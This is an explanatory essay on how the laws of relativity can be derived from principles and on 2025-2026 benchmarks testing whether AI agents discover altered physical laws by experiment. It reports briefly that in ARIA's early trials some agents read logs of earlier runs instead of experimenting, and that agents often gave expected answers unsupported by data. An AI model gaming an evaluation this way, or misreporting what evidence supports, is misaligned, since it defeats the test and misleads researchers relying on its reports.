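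In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the times light took to travel back and forth along two arms at right angles. If light moved through a stationary medium and κ were zero, the Earth's motion around the Sun should have made the times differ by about one part in 200 million, but they found no such difference. *Can Lorentz transformations be determined by the null Michelson-Morley result?* (2017) shows how this result could have identified the invariant speed as c. However, the times would also be equal with κ = 0 if light picked up the speed of its source, as a bullet does, though that would contradict Maxwell's equations. A companion paper, *The Function of the Second Postulate in Special Relativity* (Drory, 2014), argues that any measurement of κ requires a signal that travels identically in opposite directions, and this too is an assumption about nature.

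For someone who accepts the principles, choosing κ > 0 over κ = 0 takes only one bit if both are equally probable, and finding κ to three digits takes about ten more. But the principles are also claims about the world. Lévy-Leblond says we know from simple physical experience that speed is relative and acceleration is not. He also gives the example of an expanding universe, where uniformity fails because time is not the same throughout, and the formulas need not be linear. Our universe is expanding, so the derivation applies to it only over distances and times small enough that the expansion doesn't matter.

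The derivation also benefits from hindsight. Drory notes that before 1905 nobody would have thought of writing a formula in which t′ could differ from t. A reasoner that questions every assumption might write one, but Ignatowsky did so five years after Einstein.

### Lovelock's theorem

General relativity describes gravity with the metric g_ab, a set of ten numbers at each point of spacetime that converts small differences in coordinates into actual lengths and times. The law of gravity is an equation for how matter shapes the metric. One side of the equation is the stress-energy tensor T_ab, which gives the density and flow of energy and momentum. The other side must be some quantity Θ_ab that depends on the metric.

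Lovelock (1971), in *The Einstein Tensor and Its Generalizations*, found every candidate that meets three conditions. The quantity must be symmetric (Θ_ab = Θ_ba). It may depend only on the metric and its first and second derivatives, which are the rates at which the metric changes from place to place and the rates at which those rates change. Its divergence must also be zero, to match the conservation of energy and momentum on the matter side. In four dimensions, the only possibilities are

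Θ_ab = r × G_ab + q × g_ab

where G_ab is the Einstein tensor, a particular measure of curvature, and r and q are constants. Lovelock (1972) showed that the result holds even without the assumption of symmetry.

Setting Θ_ab equal to T_ab gives Einstein's equation. The constant r is related to the strength of gravity, which Cavendish measured with a balance. The constant q gives the cosmological constant, a tendency of empty space to expand or contract, which Einstein's 1915 equation did not include. In 1998 astronomers concluded from observations of distant exploding stars that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which a small non-zero q can explain.

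Different premises lead to nearly the same equation. Curiel (2016), in *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation*, requires the geometrical side to respond to a change of units in the same way as energy density does. The limit to second derivatives then follows from the proof, and only one constant remains. The result holds in any number of dimensions because the rule about units excludes the extra candidates that Lovelock found in higher dimensions, so no assumption about the number of dimensions is needed. The cosmological constant has to go on the matter side of the equation.

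The theorem cannot show that its conditions hold in nature. It assumes, for example, that the metric is the only field involved in gravity. *Modified Gravity and Cosmology* (2011) lists the conditions, such as the ban on higher derivatives, that a physicist could drop to get a different theory. Describing gravity by a metric also relies on all materials falling the same way, because no single geometry could account for both gold and copper if they fell along different paths.

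### A field of spin 2

Particle physicists reached the same equation by asking what kind of field could produce gravity in the flat spacetime of special relativity, rather than by starting from geometry. They classify fields by mass and spin. A field with mass has a limited range, while a massless one can give an inverse-square force. A spin-0 field has one number at each point, a spin-1 field has a vector, as in electromagnetism, and a spin-2 field has a symmetric table of numbers.

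Of the possible spins, only spin 2 fits gravity. With spin 1, masses would repel each other, as like charges do. With spin 0, as in Gunnar Nordström's theory, described below, gravity wouldn't bend light. Weinberg (1964), in *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory*, explained why no field of spin 3 or higher can produce a force over large distances.

Weinberg also proved that if a massless spin-2 particle carries gravity and special relativity holds, then a body's gravitational mass must equal its inertial mass. His proof thus derives the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which Eötvös measured and Einstein took as a premise. Observation is still needed, because the proof assumes the particle's mass and spin.

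Deser (1970), in *Self-Interaction and Gauge Invariance*, derived Einstein's full equation from a massless spin-2 field in flat spacetime. The simplest equation for such a field has a left side with zero divergence, so the source on the right must be conserved. Matter exchanges energy with the field, so its energy alone isn't conserved, and the source must include the field's energy too. Adding that energy changes the equation, which changes the field's energy and requires another correction to the source. The sum of this infinite series of corrections is Einstein's equation. Deser found variables in which a single correction is enough. The original flat spacetime can't be detected in the finished theory.

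Critics doubted that the procedure worked. One complaint was that the argument assumed an equation with no derivatives above the second. In *Gravity from self-interaction redux*, Deser (2009) replied that this was "as true here as it was for Einstein and Newton", and that observation supplies the starting point.

Pitts (2016), in *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics*, describes such derivations as eliminative induction, in which we list the possible theories and rule out all but one. The premises include the bending of light and stability, which excludes fields with negative energy. Pitts also points to a family of rival theories that philosophers had mostly overlooked, in which the particle that carries gravity has a tiny mass and gravity fades slightly faster than the inverse square at very large distances. The astronomer Hugo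 von Seeliger proposed a similar change to Newton's law in the 1890s.

Around 1970 physicists seemed to have eliminated these rivals. In the standard calculation, even the smallest graviton mass made light bend a quarter less than in Einstein's theory, and attempts to avoid this led to unstable theories. Pitts reports that later work challenged the calculation and, from 2010, produced versions that appeared to avoid the instability. The claim that Einstein's theory is unique therefore depends partly on which alternatives people have thought of and how well they have analysed them.

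| Derivation | Premises that rest on observation | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lorentz transformations | Steady motion makes no difference to the laws; all places, times and directions are alike; causes come before effects | κ |
| Lovelock's theorem | Spacetime has four dimensions; everything falls alike, and a metric alone describes gravity; energy and momentum are conserved; the law needs no derivatives above the second | r and q |
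| Massless spin-2 field | Special relativity holds with κ > 0; gravity attracts, bends light and has unlimited range; no second field contributes; the law needs no derivatives above the second | The strength of gravity |

### Einstein's path to 1913

Einstein had none of these theorems about gravity. He began with a conflict between special relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light, and Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly. Reasoning revealed the conflict, but special relativity rested on experiments with electricity and light, and Newton's theory on the motions of the planets.

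In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Inside a falling box, everything floats as if there were no gravity. This only works if everything falls at the same rate. If gold fell faster than copper, someone in the box would see them drift apart. Einstein turned this into a principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. A light ray crossing an accelerating box appears to curve, so gravity must bend light. By 1911 he had calculated that the Sun should deflect starlight passing its edge by 0.83 arcseconds.

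In 1912 Einstein decided he needed curved spacetime, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, showed him the geometry that Riemann and others had developed. The equations Einstein and Grossmann wrote had to agree with Newton's when gravity was weak and nothing moved fast. This requirement, the Newtonian limit, brought more than two centuries of planetary observations into the theory, since Newton's law already fitted nearly all of them.

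Einstein's notebook from that winter contains equations very close to the final ones. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, says that Einstein missed the final theory "within a hair's breadth" and that conceptual difficulties delayed it by about three years. One difficulty was an apparent failure of the Newtonian limit. Einstein expected that in a weak, unchanging field only the time part of the metric would vary and space would stay flat. He rejected his candidate equations because they didn't give this result, but in the correct theory space is slightly curved even in such a field.

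In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, called the *Entwurf* (German for "outline"). That June Einstein and another friend, the engineer Michele Besso, used it to calculate the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and they hoped to account for the difference. The *Entwurf* equations give only 18 arcseconds. Janssen and Renn (2021) describe about 50 pages of Einstein and Besso's rough calculations in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*.

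Einstein kept the theory for two more years. This was defensible, because many astronomers accepted Seeliger's explanation that dust near the Sun was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and such dust could also have accounted for the missing 25 arcseconds.

### Nordström's theory

Between 1912 and 1914 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity. It described the gravitational field with one number at each point, while Einstein's used ten. *An overview of field theories of gravity* (2024) explains that in Nordström's first version, a body's horizontal speed affected how fast it fell. Nordström corrected this, and by 1913 both his theory and Einstein's *Entwurf* agreed with special relativity where gravity was absent, predicted that all bodies fall at the same rate, and conserved energy and momentum.

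Nordström's theory respects equal fall in an even stricter sense. A planet's own gravity contributes to its mass, and Deruelle (2011), in *Nordström's scalar theory of gravity and the equivalence principle*, shows that in Nordström's theory this contribution falls like everything else. Deruelle says that general relativity is the only other theory of gravity with this property.

Einstein and the Dutch physicist Adriaan Fokker showed in 1914 that Nordström's theory can also be written as a theory of curved spacetime. The field stretches every length and time at a point by the same factor. Light follows paths along which the spacetime interval, a combination of distance and time, is zero. A zero interval stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so light travels exactly as it would without gravity.

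The table compares the three theories, using modern constants. (With these, Einstein's 0.83 arcseconds becomes 0.87.)

| | Extra motion of Mercury's orbit (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström's theory | −7 | 0 |
| *Entwurf* theory | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed | 43 | 1.75 |

The minus sign means that Nordström's theory turns Mercury's orbit the wrong way. In 1913 this didn't decide the matter in favour of the *Entwurf*, which also failed to explain Mercury. Nobody had yet measured the bending of light, and Einstein urged the Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich to do so during an eclipse. According to *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012), he wrote to Freundlich in January 1914 that he had confidence in his own theory, though he found Nordström's more natural. Freundlich travelled to Crimea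 for the eclipse that August, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned him. British astronomers measured the bending in 1919.

In 1913, a reasoner could not have chosen Einstein's theory of gravity over Nordström's from special relativity, the equal fall of all bodies and conservation of energy, because both theories were consistent with them. A preference for simplicity would probably have favoured Nordström's, which describes gravity with one number at each point instead of ten. The theorems exclude his theory only because they add premises that it violates. Lovelock's theorem assumes that all ten numbers in the metric can vary independently, whereas in Nordström's theory only their common scale can vary. The spin-2 route starts from the bending of light, which Nordström's theory does not predict.

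### November 1915

In 1915 Einstein found that the *Entwurf* theory could not treat rotation as he wanted and that his argument for its uniqueness was faulty. He returned to the kind of equations he had rejected in the notebook. On four successive Thursdays in November he presented papers to the Prussian Academy of Sciences. In the third, on 18 November, he derived 43 arcseconds per century for the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion. Janssen and Renn say that his earlier calculations with Besso undoubtedly helped him derive this so quickly.

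The final equations came on 25 November. They differed from the equations of the previous two weeks by a term that disappears where there is no matter, so they gave the same orbit for a planet moving through empty space. Einstein therefore could not have inferred the term from Mercury's orbit. With the term added, the equations implied conservation of energy and momentum, as in Lovelock's theorem.

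Einstein quoted the astronomers' figure for Mercury as 45 arcseconds, give or take five. If a wrong theory could equally well have predicted anything from −100 to 100, it had a one in 20 chance of landing between 40 and 50, so the agreement provided about four bits of evidence. That is very little for choosing among all possible equations, but it was quite useful for choosing among the few that the principles allowed. Einstein had known the figure for years, but he had no constant to adjust to match it, because the only one in his equations was the strength of gravity, which Newton's theory had already fixed.

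Einstein later said, for example in his 1933 Oxford lecture, that mathematical simplicity had led him to general relativity. Pitts describes how historians have come to give more credit to his "physical strategy", which relied on the Newtonian limit, the analogy with electromagnetism and the conservation of energy. Some argue that this strategy led him to the equations. If so, even the reasoning in his discovery depended heavily on existing physics.

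### How few data

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that there was too little data for general relativity to have come from finding patterns in it. This is correct if it refers to new data. Astronomers had known about Mercury's unexplained motion since 1859, and they measured the bending of light four years after the theory.

The old data were plentiful. Seen from the Earth, the closest point of Mercury's orbit to the Sun moves by about 5,600 arcseconds per century. About 5,025 of these come from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, and another 532 from the pull of the other planets. Astronomers had to calculate both amounts from Newton's theory and the masses of the planets, then subtract them to isolate the remaining 43. They also needed timings of Mercury's passages across the Sun going back to the seventeenth century. Einstein could use the result of all this work as a single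 number.

The principles also summarize a great deal of evidence. It took centuries of tests to establish that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, and decades of experiments on heat and work to establish conservation of energy. The relativity principle drew on experience with ships and, later, on failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through space.

Better reasoning could still have saved a lot of time. Einstein had almost the right equations in his notebook about three years before he published the final ones. Someone who avoided his mistake about weak fields could have kept them and calculated Mercury's orbit from observations already in print.

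The machine at the webcam could also do this mathematics, writing down the formulas with κ and listing Nordström's theory and Einstein's as candidates. This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's claim that it would consider general relativity. But the video provides hardly any evidence for the principles. One falling apple can't show that different materials fall alike, and because the camera never moves, the machine can't check whether the laws look the same to a moving observer. In most everyday scenes, moving things soon come to rest. An observer with no other experience might well conclude, as Aristotle did, that rest is a special state, and would then reject the relativity principle, on which the whole derivation depends.

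## How well AI agents find unfamiliar laws by experiment

The webcam machine is limited largely because it can only watch. Since 2025, researchers have been testing language models that can also run experiments. The model proposes an experiment, a simulator returns the result, and the model chooses what to try next. Researchers call a model in this loop an agent.

The simulated law has to differ from the real one, because a model trained on physics texts could otherwise recall the answer, as the video models did when they answered "9.8" without measuring anything. A model may still recall the original law when tested on an altered one. In one SciLaws-Bench problem, about how a substance absorbs light, Huang and colleagues found that all 14 models recovered the published form of the law but none recovered the full altered version.

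### Altered equations

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) starts from 12 known laws, including those for gravity, springs, refraction and radioactive decay. It alters them by changing exponents or swapping one mathematical operation for another, so that a force might fall with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The 108 altered laws span three levels of difficulty, and each appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses the inputs, say two masses and a distance, and receives the force. In the most complex, the law is one part of a larger system, and the agent sees only what the whole system does. The agent is given the system's other equations and has to work backwards to the missing one. An answer counts as correct if the equation has the right form, whatever its constants.

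GPT-5 found 73 per cent of the laws, the most of any of the 11 models. It found 92 per cent of the easiest laws in the simplest setting, but only 30 per cent of the hardest laws in the most complex one. In that last case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 14 per cent, and the other nine models each found fewer than 5 per cent.

These results come from noise-free measurements. Adding random noise at a level of 0.0001 reduced the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, by 13 to 15 per cent, though so little noise should hardly matter. If an agent measures a force at one distance and again at twice that distance, each time to one part in 10,000, it can calculate the exponent to within about 0.0002, which is easily enough to distinguish a square from a cube. As Zheng and colleagues raised the noise to 0.1, the share of correct laws kept falling, while the submitted laws predicted about as well as before.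 For simple power laws at least, the measurements were probably still precise enough to identify the correct law, and the model submitted another formula that fitted nearly as well.

Letting the models run their own code helped the weaker ones and slightly hurt most of the stronger ones. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 52 to 45 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models used the code to refine the first formula that fitted reasonably well and stopped looking for a better one.

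Some newer small models come close to the leaders of 2025. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muse-Glimmer-30B found 67 per cent of the laws in a basic loop, but only 12.5 per cent of the hardest laws in the most complex setting.

### Predicting and explaining

In NewtonBench, the agent knows which quantities the law involves. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) withholds much of that information in its 22 worlds of moving particles. In some worlds, a single force behaves strangely, such as by fading exponentially beyond a certain distance or switching between attraction and repulsion at regular intervals. Others have hidden features, such as ten invisible particles that attract the visible ones, or three kinds of particle that look alike, one of which repels.

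The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In most worlds it sets the starting positions and speeds of some particles, and in some it also sets their masses or charges. It chooses when to measure them, and the simulator returns their velocities exactly and their positions with a random error of about 5 per cent. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data so far. At the end it submits the law as computer code, with an explanation in words.

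An attempt passes only if its predictions and its explanation are both good enough. The squared error of its predictions for new particles must be less than a tenth of the variance in their positions. Its explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades it using a marking scheme that people wrote for each world. The table shows the average explanation score and typical prediction error for four of the 11 models, with the error on the same scale as the pass mark of 0.1.

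| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 worlds in at least one of five attempts, and GPT-5.5 solved eight. GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately even though it solved fewer worlds, which agrees with the finding from SciLaws-Bench that a good fit is an unreliable sign of a good law.

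Both models did badly when something was hidden. In the world with three kinds of particle, they assumed in all ten of their attempts that every particle pulled equally hard. Neither model ever released a probe close to a single isolated particle, which would have let it measure that particle's pull directly. In the world with invisible particles, neither model ever proposed that they existed. Claude Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

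Some attempts failed even though the agent had found the law. In a world with an inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 had the right force in four of its five attempts, but its code broke down when a test particle flew straight through the centre, where the formula gives an infinite force. Other quantities cannot be identified however many trajectories an agent records. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a world in which each body has a hidden charge and the force depends only on the product of two charges, so an agent can learn that product from the motion but not the two separate values.

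### Which experiments, and how many

Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the same world show how much the result can depend on how long the model chooses to measure. The force in this world alternates between attraction and repulsion. In the first attempt, the model noticed that the particles' velocities rose and fell, measured over much longer times to find the period, and submitted the correct law after four rounds. In the second, it guessed from the early motion that the force was a steady attraction that weakened with distance. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, which could not reveal the mistake because the force had no time to change, and submitted the wrong law after five rounds.

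Wiemann and colleagues also compared letting the agent choose its experiments with having a program pick the starting positions at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose, but choosing made little difference for the open-source models.

Of the two leading models, GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Claude Opus 4.7 with budgets of two, four and eight rounds. Beyond four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations and pass rate did not. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on all three measures with every increase in rounds, and at 16 rounds its explanations were better than GPT-5.5's. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

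When the relevant quantities are known and the law is simple, an agent can manage with very few measurements. Suppose a force depends on two masses and a distance as F = k × m₁ᵃ × m₂ᵇ × rᶜ. Taking logarithms gives

log F = log k + a log m₁ + b log m₂ + c log r

This has four unknowns, so four exact measurements with suitably different inputs are enough to find them all.

*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) builds this calculation into a procedure for NewtonBench's simplest setting, which has no noise. A program varies one input at a time, fits a product of powers to the results and shows the fitted equation to the model. The model proposes several laws, the program takes a few more measurements, and the model writes its final answer from the collected data. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 recovered 43 per cent of medium-difficulty laws from about nine measurements each. When it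 planned its own experiments, it recovered 38 per cent from 43 measurements each. Some of the reduction in measurements comes from the procedure's limit on the size of each batch. The automatic fit also gives the model most of the answer whenever the law is a product of powers.

How the program chose its extra measurements hardly affected how many laws it found. It found 10 of the 24 laws when it measured where the proposed laws disagreed most, and 11 when it measured at random. These results seem to conflict with those of DiscoverPhysics because the tasks are different. Almost any varied set of measurements is enough to identify a formula with three named inputs and no noise, but most random experiments will miss a force that is detectable only near an invisible particle.

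Choosing by disagreement looks more useful in those harder worlds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, had GPT-5.5 maintain several rival accounts of a DiscoverPhysics world, each with its own causes, hidden factors and equations. Before every experiment the model looked for one on which the accounts disagreed, and it recorded what each account predicted. Afterwards it revised the accounts that had failed and rejected any revision that contradicted earlier results. The share of worlds it passed in one attempt rose from 7 to 56 per cent, while the number of experiments fell from 2,206 to 1,685. Four other methods of improving the agent scored between 7 and 11 per cent. (The percentages fit a set of 11 worlds, presumably the half that is public, which may be why plain GPT-5.5 scored lower here than in the table above.)

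With this method, the same model learned far more from about a quarter fewer experiments. It had lacked good hypotheses and good tests of them, and more data of the kind it was already collecting would probably have helped much less than the method did. Because the method changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better experiments and how much from better use of the results.

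Theorems showing that seven experiments can be enough to find the causes among 100 variables assume that someone has already listed the variables. But an agent in a world with invisible particles has to suspect that they exist before it can design an experiment to find them.

### Exploring without a task

In all these tests, the agent knows that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that hint too. Its test, LongChang, puts the agent in a simulated room with coloured balls, boxes and floor tiles, and asks it only to explore freely and report what it learns. Over up to 100 turns, the agent can push, throw, hold and release objects, and design apparatus such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

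One version of the room follows ordinary physics, and 14 others each have one altered law. In one altered version, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, a constant force drives the red ball north, except for ten seconds after anyone pushes or throws something. A report counts as a discovery only if it states the law correctly, including when the law applies, and the agent's experiments support everything in the report.

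GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. The percentages imply three runs in each altered room, so GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in seven of 42 runs.

GPT-6 Astra's success with the northward force began when the red ball started to move by itself while the model was holding the blue ball, ready for a collision test. The model put off the test, timed the delay before the red ball moved, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would reset that delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but carried on with its plan. It stopped after an average of 11 turns, so it rarely had time to follow anything up.

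In another room, red and blue balls changed colours when they touched, and changed back when they touched again. Either the balls were exchanging colours, or each was flipping between red and blue. Both hypotheses predict the same result whenever a red ball touches a blue one, so repeating that collision could not have distinguished them. GPT-6 Astra instead brought two red balls together. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

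Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra:

| Condition | Runs with a discovery |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, 100 turns | 16.7% |
| Told to look for altered laws and given a clue | 28.6% |
| Unable to build apparatus | 4.8% |
| Free exploration, 500 turns | 14.3% |

The longer limit made almost no difference because the model stopped after about 40 turns in either case, sometimes with questions still open. With each of the other changes, the model succeeded in five more or five fewer runs out of 42, which could be chance. Even with the clue, the model failed in 30 runs, so noticing that something is odd is only part of the difficulty. Many of its reports were sound but incomplete. In one, the model established that the red balls in the room attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance.

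The ordinary room had no altered law, so it tested whether models would claim one anyway. Of the 12 models' 36 reports on it, 13 either did so or explained normal behaviour without enough support. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, decided that a grey tile was slippery because a ball went further on it after equal pushes. The ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. None of GPT-6 Astra's reports on this room failed.

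### Results that agents ignore

Several of these failures came after the agent had seen the crucial result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, measured how often this happens. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden network of resistors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the agents' written reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence or changes of belief. On 25 samples, its labels matched human experts' labels about 96 per cent of the time.

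In 68 per cent of the samples, and 60 per cent for tasks that depend on testing hypotheses, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. Contrary evidence led the agent to revise a belief in only 26 per cent of the samples. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

In 2026, AI agents still often gave the expected answer when the data did not support it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests on biological data in which researchers removed or reversed the evidence for the expected answer. The agents often noticed the change but gave the same answer anyway. Claude agents still received 77 per cent of the available credit when the evidence was removed, which suggests that many of their answers did not depend on the data.

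Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that changing the program around a model cannot fix this and that developers will have to train models to reason differently. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding program for 1.5 per cent. But they compared only two programs, which differed mainly in how the model wrote down its actions. Zhao and colleagues obtained a much larger gain with GPT-5.5 by using a program that made the model state its hypotheses and check them against every result.

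Yu and colleagues tested a similar program, which records each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, the program reduced the share of runs in which the model kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent, and raised the share of correct laws from 47 to 61 per cent. The share of runs that failed because the model considered too few kinds of law fell less, from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping a record therefore seems to solve only part of the problem, mainly by improving how the model handles hypotheses it has already proposed.

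### What the scores measure

Scores have risen quickly from one model to the next. Given five attempts, GPT-5.4 solved one DiscoverPhysics world and GPT-5.5 solved eight. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, describes a similar rise in another test. ARIA's agent, Albert, had up to 24 hours in each of five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules, and scores increased considerably over the six months to June 2026.

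The rise was uneven. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two, but in a world about causes, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relation and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics. These scores are generous, because ARIA counted each model's best of three runs and did not penalise false rules. In early trials, some agents tried to read the logs of previous runs instead of experimenting, until the researchers blocked access.

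Wiemann and colleagues ran the models at their default settings and note that more reasoning time might have raised the scores.

AI judges add further uncertainty, and in LongChang the judge may have decided the ranking. GPT-6 Astra stated the altered law correctly in eight runs and Claude Opus 5 in seven. But the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, found enough support in nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reports and in none of Claude Opus 5's. A single unsupported claim fails a report, which puts Claude Opus 5 at a disadvantage because it explored for 86 turns, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 39, and probably had more to report. The judge also comes from the same company as the winning model, and no human checked the evaluation. Claude Opus 5's score of zero is therefore not good evidence that only one model could find these laws.

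The simulated worlds are much simpler than a real laboratory. DiscoverPhysics has at most a few dozen particles, and its simulator reports their positions as numbers, so the agent doesn't have to find objects in an image or work out where the camera is. It doesn't have to allow for draughts either. An agent with a perfect score would still need the bridge rules that link a law to a video.

The laws are also more familiar than they look. Wiemann and colleagues describe their worlds as "deliberately curated rather than genuinely novel". The force that fades exponentially, for example, has the form that the physicist Hideki Yukawa proposed in 1935 for the force inside atomic nuclei. A model that finds it has recognised a formula from its training data in an unexpected setting. Physicists use this skill constantly, but it is easier than inventing a kind of law that nobody has written down.

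## Whether an AI with only the older record could find relativity

Researchers can test whether an AI can invent a new kind of law by withholding a known one from its training data. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could reach general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that managed this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all human cognitive abilities.

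Hassabis had used relativity as a test before. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him pointing out that programs play Go at world-champion level and asking whether a program could have invented the game. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, and he was still proposing the test, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

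Unlike the machine with the webcam, this AI would start with Maxwell's equations, tables of planetary positions and the results of centuries of experiments.

### What the cutoff date leaves in

Special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Hermann Minkowski's treatment of space and time as a single four-dimensional geometry were all in print by 1911. In 1907 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on all this would start about where Einstein was a year before he and Grossmann began work on their equations.

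*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a harder version of Hassabis's test. The record stops at 1901, and the AI has to produce the work Einstein published in 1905: special relativity, E = mc², the theory that light comes in packets, and an explanation of Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid.

In May 2026 five researchers published a more general Einstein Test, in which a committee chooses a historical breakthrough only after developers hand over their system's design and training procedure. The committee assembles the knowledge that came before the breakthrough, and the system may learn from nothing else. The testers tell the system which problems puzzled scientists at the time, without drawing attention to facts whose importance became clear only later. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

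The system may also request experiments. Experts give it the result if equipment of the period could have produced it, even if nobody had done the experiment. This could give the AI an advantage over Einstein. Astronomers in 1912 could photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse, given clear weather, so a system with the 1911 record could request a measurement of how much the Sun bends starlight. The result would rule out both Nordström's theory and the *Entwurf*, which Einstein didn't abandon until 1915.

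### Hla's model

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried a small version of the experiment. He trained Machina Mirabilis, a language model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then described to it some of the observations that led to relativity and quantum theory, and checked whether its answers contained the new ideas. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which draws on an article in *Nature*, reports that the model mostly failed. It wrote plausible physics in the style of its sources but seemed not to understand how the phenomena were connected.

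The most promising answer from Hla's model concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Blue light can do this where red light, however bright, can't. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency. The model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

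That is close to Einstein's idea, but the model may have been repeating an older one. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a great many independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Pulses alone also don't explain why colour matters more than brightness. To explain that, the model would have had to connect a pulse's energy with its frequency.

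Hla's prompts gave the model a good deal of help. For general relativity, he included the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift, which led Einstein to connect gravity with acceleration. Even if the model had answered correctly, Hla would have supplied one of the hardest steps. A bare list of observations can also be a large hint. Suppose physics in 1900 had 1,000 unexplained results, and a tester shows the model the three that turned out to matter. There are about 166 million ways to choose three results from 1,000, so the choice supplies about 27 bits of information, enough to pick one theory from a list of 100 million. If the tester then reads 1,000 answers and reports only the best, that can add another ten bits.

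Later text in the training data can mislead too. Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine built a larger model, Talkie-1930. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes it as having 13 billion parameters and learning only from English texts published before 1931. Yet 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. The dates on historical documents are not always right, and digitising can mix material from different periods. For example, a book catalogued under 1890 may be a reprint with a preface from 1960. In a test of whether a model can find relativity, a single paragraph of later text could give away the answer.

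Hints and leaks make success easier, so they can't explain why Hla's model failed. Its small training set may be a better explanation. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla's model. The 4-billion-parameter models in *History LLMs* learned from a larger collection of old text, but even that has only 80 billion tokens, and much of it is newspapers, letters and government documents. Many of the physics papers that mattered to Einstein were in German, so a collection limited to English would miss them.

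Talkie-1930's developers compared it with a "modern twin", a similar model trained on modern text. The same comparison would help with Hla's model. If its modern twin couldn't solve ordinary university physics problems, the original's failure would be very weak evidence about whether AI can invent theories.

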